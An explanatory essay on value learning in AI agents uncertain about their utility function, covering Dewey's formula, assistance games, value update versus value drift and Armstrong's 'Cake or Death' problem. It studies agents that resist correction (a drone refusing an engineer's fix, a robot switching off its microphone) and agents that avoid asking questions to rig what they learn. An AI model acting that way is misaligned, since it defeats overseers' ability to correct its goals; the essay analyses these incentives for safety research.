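# Value updating and value drift in agents that are uncertain about their utility function

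## Agents that do not know their own utility function

A value learner is an artificial agent that acts on its best estimate of a goal it does not fully know. Standard models of rational choice give an agent one fixed goal and let only its beliefs about the world change. AI safety researchers wanted a less rigid model because nobody can write human values into a program with much confidence. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) called that task very challenging and warned that mistakes might do serious harm. This difficulty led to the suggestion that an agent should acquire its values during development, somewhat as children do. A value learner starts with several candidate goals, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it learns.

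An agent that is uncertain about its utility function may change its behaviour because it has learned more about its goal or because its goal has changed. Suppose a gardening robot mows on Monday because it estimates that its owner most likely wants a neat lawn. That evening the owner mentions a fondness for wild flowers, and on Tuesday the robot lets the grass grow. The robot may have been trying to satisfy its owner all along and now have a better idea of what that requires, or its goal may have changed from short grass to long grass. Its behaviour fits both explanations. Designers need to tell them apart because they want the agent to correct a wrong guess about its goal without sliding into a goal that nobody chose.

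### Utility, priors and conditioning

A utility function assigns each possible outcome or history a number that measures how well it serves the agent's purposes. In this literature, saying that an agent "wants" something means little more than that its utility function gives that thing a high number. For example, a walker might assign 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 5 to a dry walk carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked.

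Those numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which uses them to explain expected utility, the average of the utilities an act might lead to, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, EU(A) = Σₒ P(o | A) × U(o), where A is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. With a 60% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they were 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

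A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it receives a given piece of evidence. The gardening robot might begin with 50% for a lawn, 30% for a meadow and 20% for a vegetable bed. Conditioning is the revision of those probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the simplest case, in which the agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. If the owner rules out vegetables, the robot moves to 62.5% for a lawn and 37.5% for a meadow, which keeps their ratio at five to three. When evidence favours one possibility without ruling out the others, the agent multiplies each prior probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility held, and then rescales.

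### Why a maximiser protects its utility function

An agent that knows its utility function seems to have a strong reason to keep it. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the best-known version of the argument. An agent considering a change to its goal predicts what its later self would do with the new goal, and judges that future by its current goal, usually rating it low. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist talks into burning books. The agent would then stop serving its original goal and start working against it. Omohundro concluded that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, with a few odd exceptions. For instance, an agent in a conflict might gain by adopting a visible desire to retaliate even when doing so harms itself, because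 this would deter attackers.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it scores the future. In the paper's model, every action also selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. An agent that scores each future moment by the function it will hold at that moment does best to adopt one that gives everything the maximum utility. An agent that scores by its current function, but ignores how a rewrite would alter its later choices, is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself by accident. An agent preserves its goals only if it uses its current function and also predicts how a rewrite would change its behaviour. One example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its utility to a constant 1. The program will not use the bug if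 it scores the future by its current function and predicts that doing so would make its later self play worse chess.

So only certain designs have the drive. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that several common methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, do not meet the conditions, and that this may be especially true where the agent learns its utility function.

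Philosophers have also challenged the basis of the argument. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the required means to a goal it has, because by the time the failure occurs it no longer has the goal. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with a case adapted from it. Marian intends to paint a wall blue over two days and knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says that if she does not press it, she goes wrong on the first day, when she still has the goal and pressing the button is a necessary means to it. This reply looks right for any agent that scores whole futures by its present utility function, as the agents discussed here do. A defender of the paper granted in the same discussion that an agent might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental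 rationality alone.

This is a problem for the most obvious way to build a value learner, which is to replace the agent's utility function as it learns, say with u₁ on Monday and u₂ on Tuesday. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that foresees the replacement and evaluates Tuesday's outcomes by u₁ has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that does not learn. For example, the gardening robot would switch off its microphone on Monday evening so that it would keep cutting the lawn short.

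### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put the uncertainty inside the quantity that the agent maximises. Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions in place of a single one, and a rule that gives each of them a probability in the light of everything the agent has done and observed. In slightly shortened notation, it chooses

best action = argmaxₐ Σₕ P₁(h | h₀, a) × [ Σᵤ P₂(u | h) × u(h) ]

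The symbols mean the following.

- h₀ is the history so far: all the agent's actions and observations up to now.
- a is an action open to the agent, and argmaxₐ picks the action for which everything to its right is largest.
- h is one complete history, running from the beginning through h₀ to the end of the period the agent plans for. Σₕ adds up over all such histories.
- P₁(h | h₀, a) is the probability that h comes about, given the history so far and action a. This is the agent's model of the world.
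- u is one candidate utility function, and Σᵤ adds up over the pool.
- P₂(u | h) is the probability that u is the correct function, given everything in h.
- u(h) is the number that u gives to h.

Before any evidence arrives, P₂ is the agent's prior over utility functions. A fixed linking rule determines how P₂ responds to evidence by specifying how probable each candidate function is, given facts about the world such as what people say or do. Dewey acknowledges how much depends on this rule, since the agent can learn any initially unknown utility function provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function.

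*Value learners & wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, motivates the design with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. To use invented numbers, suppose one candidate utility function assigns 10 to a delivery at home and 0 to a delivery at work, the other does the reverse, and the drone starts with 60% probability on the first. Flying straight home has an expected utility of 6. The drone could also phone first, which lowers utility by 1 under either candidate because the sandwich gets cold. In every history that contains a phone call, P₂ assigns probability 1 to the right address and the drone gets a utility of 9, so it phones. Because the formula evaluates each future with the probabilities that would hold in that future, it gives the agent a reason to find out which candidate is correct. It can also give the agent a reason to arrange convenient evidence,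 a problem Armstrong calls motivated value selection.

The designer of a value learner that averages over candidate utility functions has to fix a common scale for the candidates as well as their probabilities. The units of a single utility function are arbitrary, so multiplying all its scores by three changes no decision. With several candidates, rescaling one can change which option has the highest average. For example, if a walker gives even odds to the two sets of umbrella scores above, taking the umbrella averages 4.5 and leaving it averages 4.2. Tripling the second set doesn't change how that set ranks the options, but leaving the umbrella now averages 8.6 and taking it 8.5.

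### The assistance game

Dewey's formula does not specify where evidence about the utility function should come from. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed getting it from a human who already knows that function. The proposal builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward function (the name for a utility function in reinforcement learning) from behaviour. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that they want coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. The paper therefore gives the robot a fixed objective, to optimise the human's reward, which it pursues better as it learns what that reward is.

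An assistance game is a model in which a human and a robot share the human's utility function, but only the human knows it. A parameter θ determines what the human values. It is drawn at the start from a prior that both players know, and only the human sees it. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The value of θ never changes.

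In one example from the paper, the two players make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items; the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating all values as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that θ is above one half and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human instead gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot infers that θ is near one half and makes 50 of each, which raises the total from 47.84 to 51. The human's teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward; neither is a separate objective.

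Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) set out the principles behind such games in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what these are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty can give the robot a reason to let a human switch it off.

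### Uncertain values, unstable values and changed beliefs

A person who takes an umbrella one day and leaves it at home the next may have changed their behavior for any of several reasons. In the first example, the person scores the outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 and takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%.

*A change of mind about facts.* A new forecast cuts the chance of rain to 40%. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected score of 6, compared with 5 for taking it, so the walker leaves it. The walker's scores for the possible outcomes have not changed.

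*Instability of values.* The forecast stays at 60%, but overnight the walker starts to mind rain less and now scores the outcomes at 8, 4 and 2. The walker leaves the umbrella at home without having learned anything.

When the uncertainty is about values, the walker does not know which set of scores is right. The walker puts both sets on a common scale, gives them even odds, and takes the umbrella. The walker then remembers enjoying getting soaked last year, concludes that the second set is right, and leaves the umbrella at home.

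Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, distinguish uncertainty about values from instability of values. A person is uncertain about values at a given time if they cannot then decide how to rank them or how far apart they are. The walker's doubt is about distances, since both sets of scores put the outcomes in the same order. Values are unstable if their ranking or the distances between them change over time. Either condition can occur without the other, and uncertainty about values can remain when the facts are clear. A doctor may know exactly what a course of antibiotics will do and still not know how to weigh the patient's good against the spread of resistant bacteria. Their everyday example of instability, parents who drop the bedtime rules after a bad day at work, is less convincing, because the parents may be failing to act on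 a ranking they still hold.

With people, such doubts are hard to settle. Hermerén and colleagues themselves say that new experiences can make values unstable, and an experience that changes someone's values may look the same to an observer as one that reveals them. A value learner is easier to examine, at least in theory, because its candidate utility functions, prior and linking rule are explicit.

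### Value update and value drift

Those parts can therefore distinguish learning about values from changing them. A **value update** is a change in the agent's probabilities over candidate utility functions that follows from its fixed prior, its linking rule and the evidence. **Value drift** is a change in the prior, the candidates or the linking rule, or a change in the probabilities that does not follow from them and the evidence.

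The gardening robot in the earlier example assigns a probability of 62.5% to its owner wanting a lawn and 37.5% to a meadow. Suppose that, under its linking rule, an owner who wants a meadow would praise wild flowers with probability 0.8, and an owner who wants a lawn would do so with probability 0.1. After Monday evening's remark, the robot should assign about 83% to the meadow. If it does, Tuesday's long grass is the result of a value update. If the same remark raises the probability to 99%, or a software fault changes the 0.8 to 0.2, or somebody adds a putting green to the list of candidates, the change is value drift. An engineer who corrects a badly chosen linking rule also causes drift, even though the correction may greatly improve the robot's estimate of what its owner wants, because drift is defined here by where a change came from and not by whether it was good.

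Later sections test both definitions, beginning with the assumption beneath them: that an agent which only ever updates is still after the same thing.

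## Why updating under a fixed prior leaves the agent's values unchanged

A value learner may favour different goals at different times while still maximising the same function. This follows from Dewey's formula whenever the agent's candidate utility functions, prior and linking rule stay fixed. The argument has five steps, in which u is a candidate utility function and h is a complete history.

1. Each candidate gives every complete history a number, u(h). The candidates are fixed, so these numbers never change.
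2. The prior and the linking rule determine how probable each candidate is, given everything that happens in a history. They are fixed too, so P(u | h) is a constant for each candidate and each complete history.
3. The agent scores a complete history with the probabilities that would hold at the end of that history. It multiplies each u(h) by P(u | h) and adds up the products.
4. Every complete history therefore has a single score, W(h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h). Every term on the right is constant, so W is constant.
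5. At each moment the agent takes the action with the highest expected score, Σₕ P(h | history so far, action) × W(h). New evidence lengthens the history so far, which changes how probable the various complete histories are. It does not change W.

So the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser with utility function W. When its values appear to change, only its beliefs about which history it is in have changed. *Value learners & wireheading* says that changing utility functions on the basis of the history "just gives you back a utility function". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the same sum for agents that learn a reward function, and notes that maximising its expected value is equivalent to maximising expected reward under whatever function the agent will have learned by the end.

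The third step is easy to get wrong. Armstrong shows what happens without it, using an agent that is evenly split on whether it is right to bake cakes for people or to kill them. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it scores its later actions with today's even odds, it expects to bake one cake if the answer is cake and to cause three deaths if the answer is death, but it counts each result at half value. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead scores each future with the probabilities it would hold in that future, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks. The first version has no constant W because its scores depend on the probabilities it holds when it calculates them, so they change whenever it learns something.

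### A worked example: the delivery drone

The sandwich drone from the previous section starts with a probability of 0.6 that its customer is at home and 0.4 that the customer is at work. A delivery to the right place is worth 10. Without further evidence, the drone would fly to the customer's home, which has an expected utility of 6, compared with 4 for work.

Before the drone leaves, the customer's phone sends an automatic status message, which is either "at work" or "at home". The linking rule includes the phone's reliability: it sends "at work" with probability 0.9 if the customer is at work and 0.2 if the customer is at home. The message turns out to be "at work". By Bayes' rule, the probability of work becomes

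(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

Flying to work now has an expected utility of 7.5 and flying home has 2.5. The drone's preferred destination has changed from home to work, but W has not changed. Two possible messages and two possible deliveries make four complete histories. Anyone who knows the drone's candidates, prior and linking rule can calculate the histories' scores before the phone sends a message.

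| Message | Delivery | W |
|---|---|---|
| "At work" | Work | 7.50 |
| "At work" | Home | 2.50 |
| "At home" | Home | 9.23 |
| "At home" | Work | 0.77 |

The drone's initial figures are averages of these scores. It expects the message "at work" with probability 0.48 and "at home" with probability 0.52, so flying home regardless of the message is worth 0.48 × 2.50 + 0.52 × 9.23 = 6. The same calculation gives 4 for flying to work. When the message "at work" arrives, the drone rules out the two histories that contain the other message, and the delivery to work has the higher score of the two that remain. The drone also has a reason to wait for the message, because reading it and then choosing the better destination is worth 8.4.

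The drone never becomes certain. Its probability for work is still 0.75 when it lands, and W reflects that uncertainty. Armstrong considers this an attractive property of the weighted sum because an agent can remain unsure what is right even after collecting all the relevant information.

We could also describe the example more simply by giving the drone a single utility function that assigns 10 to reaching the customer, wherever the customer is, and making it uncertain about the customer's location. It would make exactly the same choices. *Value learners & wireheading* acknowledges that value learning is needlessly indirect for a case like this. But the equivalence shows that uncertainty about which utility function is correct can affect a decision in the same way as uncertainty about an ordinary fact.

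Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until they learn that the left-hand one is the winner. Their new preference for that ticket is derived from this information and a more fundamental preference for winning, which they already had. Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, formalizes this distinction. A person has a fixed utility for every possible world, and the value of a prospect is the average utility of the worlds in which it comes true, weighted by their probabilities. Learning something changes the probabilities but not the utilities. In a value learner, W corresponds to those fixed utilities.

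It is less clear that all human changes of preference work this way. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in prices and incomes could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising while preferences stayed stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that such a model can capture every change, and Strohmaier and Messerli argue that fundamental preferences sometimes do change. One of their examples is a child who wants to be a firefighter but grows up to prefer working as a tax accountant.

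### Where drift can enter

A value learner can change in its probabilities, in the parts that are supposed to stay fixed, or in how it carries out its decisions. The table shows how the definitions of value update and value drift apply to the drone.

| Case | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The message "at work" arrives and the probability of work rises from 0.4 to 0.75 | Probabilities, by conditioning | Value update |
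| The probability of work rises to 0.75 before any message arrives | Probabilities, without evidence | Value drift |
| The message "at work" arrives and the probability of work rises to 0.95 | Probabilities, by more than the linking rule allows | Value drift |
| An engineer raises the starting probability of work to 0.8 | Prior | Value drift |
| An engineer adds a third candidate, for delivery to the gym | Candidates | Value drift |
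| An engineer lowers the chance of a false "at work" message from 0.2 to 0.03 | Linking rule | Value drift |
| The probability of work is correctly 0.75, but a steering fault takes the drone home | Execution only | Neither |

The steering fault is a serious mistake, but the drone's estimate of what it should do is still right. A fault in the arithmetic of conditioning, by contrast, leaves the drone with probabilities that don't follow from its prior and linking rule, so it counts as drift even if nobody changed the prior or the rule.

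Behaviour alone may not reveal drift. If the drone flies to work before any message arrives, an observer who knows its original probabilities can tell that something is wrong, because by those probabilities it chose an option worth 4 over one worth 6. The jump to 0.95 is harder to spot, because the drone would also have flown to work at 0.75. But suppose the drone can again phone the customer and find out for certain, which lowers its utility by 1. At 0.75, phoning is worth 9 and flying straight to work is worth 7.5, so it phones. At 0.95, flying straight there seems to be worth 9.5, so the drift stops it from phoning.

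Even an observer who can read the probability of 0.95 cannot tell from it whether the error is in the prior or the linking rule. A false-message rate of about 0.03 would produce that number, and so would a starting probability for work of about 0.81. To locate the error, the observer needs to know the prior and the linking rule from before the message came.

A value learner also has a reason to protect those parts of itself. Everitt and colleagues, whose self-modification theorem appeared in the previous section, suggest that their work may help research on value learning because a utility function does not need to penalise self-modification explicitly. W is an ordinary utility function, so the same reasoning applies to it. Suppose an engineer offers the drone the new false-message rate of 0.03. The drone can predict that it would then stop phoning after an "at work" message. By its present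 W, keeping the old rate is worth 9.12 and accepting the new one 8.4, so it would refuse if it could. It would refuse even if the engineer had good evidence that the phone was more reliable than the drone's designers had assumed, unless its linking rule already let it learn from such evidence. This is a serious problem when the original prior is bad.

### Does every agent keep its values?

A critic might object that this result comes too easily, because if a value learner always has an unchanging W, then perhaps every agent does, including one whose goals change. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct such a function. The function assigns 1 to an action if the agent would in fact take it after the history so far, and 0 to every other action. Whatever the agent does, it maximises this function. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature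 that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a function that returns 1 for whatever the creature does. Armstrong grants in a footnote that any decision-making agent can be modelled as maximising a utility function, though possibly a very complicated one.

A drone that flies to work before any message arrives can be described as maximising one utility function from the start, if we assign 1 to that flight and 0 to everything else. We could do the same for any behaviour, so by this reasoning nothing could ever count as value drift.

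To answer this objection, the designers have to specify the candidates, the prior and the linking rule in advance. W then rules out some behaviour. It implies that a drone without a message will fly home if it has to choose a destination, so a drone that flies to work instead has either drifted or made a mistake. A function built to fit the drone's behaviour rules out nothing, so it can't be used as a test. The objection does show that finding *some* function that fits everything an agent has done is not enough. To claim that a value learner has kept its values, an engineer needs a record of its fixed parts from when it started.

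That requirement may be hard to meet in practice. Armstrong points out that an agent need not store its candidates separately as long as it can calculate or estimate their weighted sum. Storing them separately could be impossible if there are very many. But if the agent doesn't store them separately, an inspector has no list of candidates and no separate probabilities to compare with the linking rule.

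Specifying the fixed parts in advance also doesn't make them sensible. According to *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, any process for learning rewards is a mapping from histories to probabilities over reward functions. A designer could choose an absurd mapping, specifying that the customer is always at work on Tuesdays, or that the correct address is whichever one the drone last typed into its own log. Both rules produce a constant W. Under the second, a drone that finds the office easier to reach can type in the office address and deliver there. The resulting change in its probabilities is, by definition, a value update.

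Looking at W will not expose a rule like that because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, W does not show whether a learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent can shift its expected result by its choice of actions. Suppose we take the W that comes from the drone's self-written log and build a second drone whose only candidate is W itself, with probability 1 whatever happens. The two drones behave identically, but the first can choose what it will "learn", while the second has nothing to learn and so no learning process to rig. Armstrong and colleagues therefore evaluate the learning process directly, and leave aside whether the agent's overall reward function or its behaviour is flawed.

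I think the fixed-prior result shows that the agent's overall goal stays constant, but it doesn't show that the goal is good.

### Agents that cannot plan to the end

The argument assumes that the agent scores complete histories. No real agent could consider every possible course of a long life, so a designer might have it look only N steps ahead. If that window moves forward with the agent, the agent's values change. With N = 3, the agent at step 1 maximises a function of what happens at steps 1, 2 and 3. At step 2 it maximises a function of steps 2, 3 and 4. This is a different function, because step 4 had no weight before and now has as much as the others.

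According to *Value learners & wireheading*, an agent of this kind will want to modify itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on, so that its later selves keep working on the period it cares about now. From its present point of view, a later self that looks a full N steps ahead has undergone undesirable value drift. The discussion below the post gives the example of a hedonist who cares only about the next three years, takes out a loan that falls due after three years, and plans to spend it all on pleasure. Two years from now, the hedonist will again be looking three years ahead and will be worrying about the repayment. By today's standards, the best plan includes some way to stop the later self from worrying.

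An agent can act on this conflict without rewriting itself. The same post considers a Go program that looks a moderate number of moves ahead. If the program could predict how its later self would evaluate positions, it might play a weaker move now to limit that later self's options.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that a moving window can leave an agent with nothing. In its example, the agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next one prefers to wait a step and collect 2/3. At the second step it could collect 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits again, and it goes on waiting forever. An agent that multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay values the rewards at the first four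 steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it plans to collect at the third step and does so.

They also prove exactly when an agent will stick to its plans. Suppose the agent at step k gives weight d(k, t) to a reward at step t. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for every k, there is a constant αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The weights at each later step must be a rescaled copy of the original weights for the remaining steps. Rescaling a whole utility function does not change any decision, so this is the same requirement as keeping W fixed. An agent that discounts rewards by a constant factor per step meets it, as does one that cares about everything up to a fixed final date. A moving window fails because it gives positive weight to steps that originally had none.

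There are ways to limit the problem, but each has a drawback. A fixed final date works, though Lattimore and Hutter point out that the designer must know the agent's lifetime beforehand. The agent could instead take tomorrow's window into account when it plans today. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains that this defeats the purpose, because tomorrow's plan would depend on the window for the day after, and so on, until the agent again had to plan for its whole future. Lattimore and Hutter also show that nearly consistent weights lead to only small losses, so rounding errors should do little harm. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs, even though many search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

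The period over which the agent plans also has to stay fixed. A designer who checked only the candidate utility functions, the prior and the linking rule would miss a change in this period, since all three would stay the same.

### Small errors in choosing

An agent might plan over the right period and still choose a slightly suboptimal action. If the agent cannot modify itself, this mistake is an error in execution and does not change its goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that such mistakes can do much more damage if the agent can rewrite itself.

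In this model, the agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts later utility by a factor γ per step. Each action also selects the policy that the agent will follow at the next step. At the start, the agent's choice falls short of the best available one by at most ε in total discounted utility. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the start, so the loss measured from step t can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), the most utility that the agent could obtain from then on. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the possible loss is about 1 at step 23 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 45. By then, an agent that began with the right goal could be following a policy unrelated to that goal.

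Tětek and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises perfectly but the utility it assigns at each step is wrong by up to ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), a bound that does not grow with time. Such an agent would never rewrite itself in a way that looked worse by its own slightly mistaken standard. The loss from a wrong model of the world or a wrong discount factor also does not grow with time. For a value learner, this suggests that a slightly wrong W may be less dangerous in the long run than careless optimisation of the right one.

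These figures describe the worst case for an agent that can rewrite itself without limit and that no human can correct. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. Still, the agent has little reason to prevent the decline, because its total loss in discounted utility never exceeds ε. The designers may care a great deal, especially if they introduced the discount only because planning for the distant future was too hard to compute.

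## Testing whether an agent can expect its values to move

An agent that revises its probabilities by conditioning cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower them on average. If the delivery drone expected the next message to make it more confident, on average, that its customer is at work, it would already have grounds to be more confident. Designers can use this property to test a value learner. The test detects a fault that the fixed-prior account does not cover, which is that an agent whose prior and linking rule never change may still gain by choosing what it hears about its own goal.

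### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis h the probability P(h) and is about to observe either o or its opposite, not-o. If it conditions, its new probability will be P(h | o) in one case and P(h | not-o) in the other. Weighting each by the chance of the observation gives the probability it expects to hold afterwards:

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o)
= P(h and o) + P(h and not-o)
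= P(h).

The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability, and the third holds because whenever h is true, either o or not-o is also true. Armstrong calls this result "conservation of expected evidence", a name taken from a LessWrong post.

The drone example confirms this. The drone's probability that the customer is at work starts at 0.4 and moves to 0.75 if the message is "at work" or to about 0.077 if it is "at home". Weighted by the chances of the two messages, the average is 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.077 = 0.4. The drone knows that its probability will change and that a fall is slightly more likely than a rise, but the rise would be larger, so the expected change is zero.

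### What free information is worth

An agent can have good reason to seek evidence even though it can't predict which way the evidence will move it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if an agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning, making a free observation before it chooses never lowers its expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

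The proof compares the agent's options with and without the observation. Without it, the agent has to pick one act to cover every possible result. With it, the agent can pick the best act for each result, and it can still pick the same act every time, so it can't do worse. The table splits the drone's expected utility by the message the phone sends.

| Plan | Part from "at work" | Part from "at home" | Total |
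|---|---|---|---|
| Always fly to work | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Always fly home | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Follow the message | 3.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

The drone would therefore give up as much as 2.4 to read the message.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out the theorem's conditions. The observation must not require the agent to give up anything it values, and it must tell the agent exactly which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true. It may change the agent's beliefs about the events on which an act's success depends, but it must not change those events.

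Ahmed and Salow think people should be less sure of the theorem than they usually are. One of their counterexamples is a clock with a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance shows where the hand is pointing only to within one position. If it points at 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. So a glance makes "even" two-thirds likely when the position is odd, and "odd" two-thirds likely when it is even. Someone offered a bet on either one that costs 60 cents and returns a dollar if it wins will buy the losing bet every time after looking, and would do better not to look. The average is still correct, because "odd" has a probability of one half before the glance and an equal chance of moving to one third or two thirds afterwards. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which people cannot always tell what evidence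 they have received, but it does show that a probability can keep the right average while moving away from the truth in every case.

A value learner can violate Good's conditions in a more ordinary way, when asking a question about its goal changes which goal counts as correct.

### Cake or Death

Armstrong explores this possibility with the agent from the previous section, which is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if producing it is the right goal. Armstrong gives three versions of this problem, which he calls "Cake or Death" after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

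The naive agent makes the mistake described in the previous section. It doesn't know how its programmer would answer, and it refuses to ask because it judges its future acts by its present values. If it instead judges them by the values it would hold after hearing the answer, it asks, as we would expect from Good's theorem.

In the sophisticated version, the agent uses the same better way of scoring but has also worked out that the programmer would answer "cake". Its linking rule responds only to answers the programmer actually gives, so its probabilities stay at even odds until it asks. If it asks, it will become certain that cake is right and bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths. Since it gives even odds that death is right, this is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent chooses not to ask.

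If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. The agent would then sacrifice up to 1.5 units of utility to make sure somebody told it "cake". In the discussion below *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a 2014 post on related problems, a commenter compares the agent to a child who knows their mother would forbid a cookie if they asked, but who considers it permitted until she says otherwise and so doesn't ask.

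Good's theorem does not apply here because asking changes the value of the act as well as informing the agent. Under this linking rule, three deaths are worth 1.5 if the agent never asks and nothing if it asks and the programmer answers "cake". A comment below *Proper value learning through indifference* makes the general point that an agent can treat its correct utility function as something to discover only if it thinks that none of its actions affect whatever the designers have defined as correct.

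Nothing has drifted here: the jump from 0.5 to 1 after the programmer speaks is a value update. What has gone wrong is that the agent can predict the jump. Armstrong's remedy is a requirement called "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate utility function u and every available action a,

E[ P(u is correct | a) ] = P(u is correct).

The left side is the average probability the agent expects to give u after taking action a. The **expectation test** requires that no action change the average value judgement the agent expects to hold later. It still permits large changes. An agent that considers both answers equally likely can ask and move its probability for cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, since these average to 0.5. But an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already give cake a probability of 1. It then gains nothing by not asking, because three deaths are worth 0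 whether it asks or not.

*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* restates the test as a comparison between actions, because doing nothing is also an action. The average after asking must equal the average after not asking. A reader of *Cake, or death!*, an earlier post on the problem, suggested getting the same result by redefining possible worlds. Armstrong's worlds contain only what actually happens, so a world in which the agent never asks contains no answer. If each world also specified what the programmer *would* say, the agent could not avoid the answer by not asking.

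### Why the test must hold given every fact

The third version, which mixes values with facts, passes the expectation test but still goes wrong. The agent can now make either three of one thing (the "easy" one) or one of the other (the "hard" one), and it will learn which is which before it has to act. At even odds it plans to make three of the easy thing, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Suppose a reliable source would tell the agent that "the moral value is the hard one". Once the agent also knew which option was hard, it would make one of that, worth 1, so it would rather not hear the statement. If it expected to hear that the moral value was the easy one, it would strongly prefer to ask, because it could then make three of the right thing.

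The expectation test doesn't detect this. The table gives the probability that cake is correct once the agent knows which option is easy.

| | Cake is easy | Cake is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hears "the moral value is the hard one" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The agent avoids hearing it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hearing the statement moves the probability by a half whichever option is easy. The shifts go in opposite directions, so they vanish from the average. Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement. For every candidate u, every action a and every fact h,

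E[ P(u is correct | h, a) ] = P(u is correct | h).

If h is trivially true, this requirement is just the original test. It must also hold for other relevant facts because the agent will know some of them when it acts, and its choice will depend on its probabilities given those facts. If the designers exempted even one relevant fact, shifts could cancel out on average across that fact but still give an agent that knows it a reason to avoid or seek the news.

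Under the stronger requirement, an agent that knows what the source would say must give cake a probability of 0 if cake is easy to make and 1 if cake is hard to make, even if it never listens to the source. It will make one of the hard item whether or not it listens, so it gains nothing by avoiding the source.

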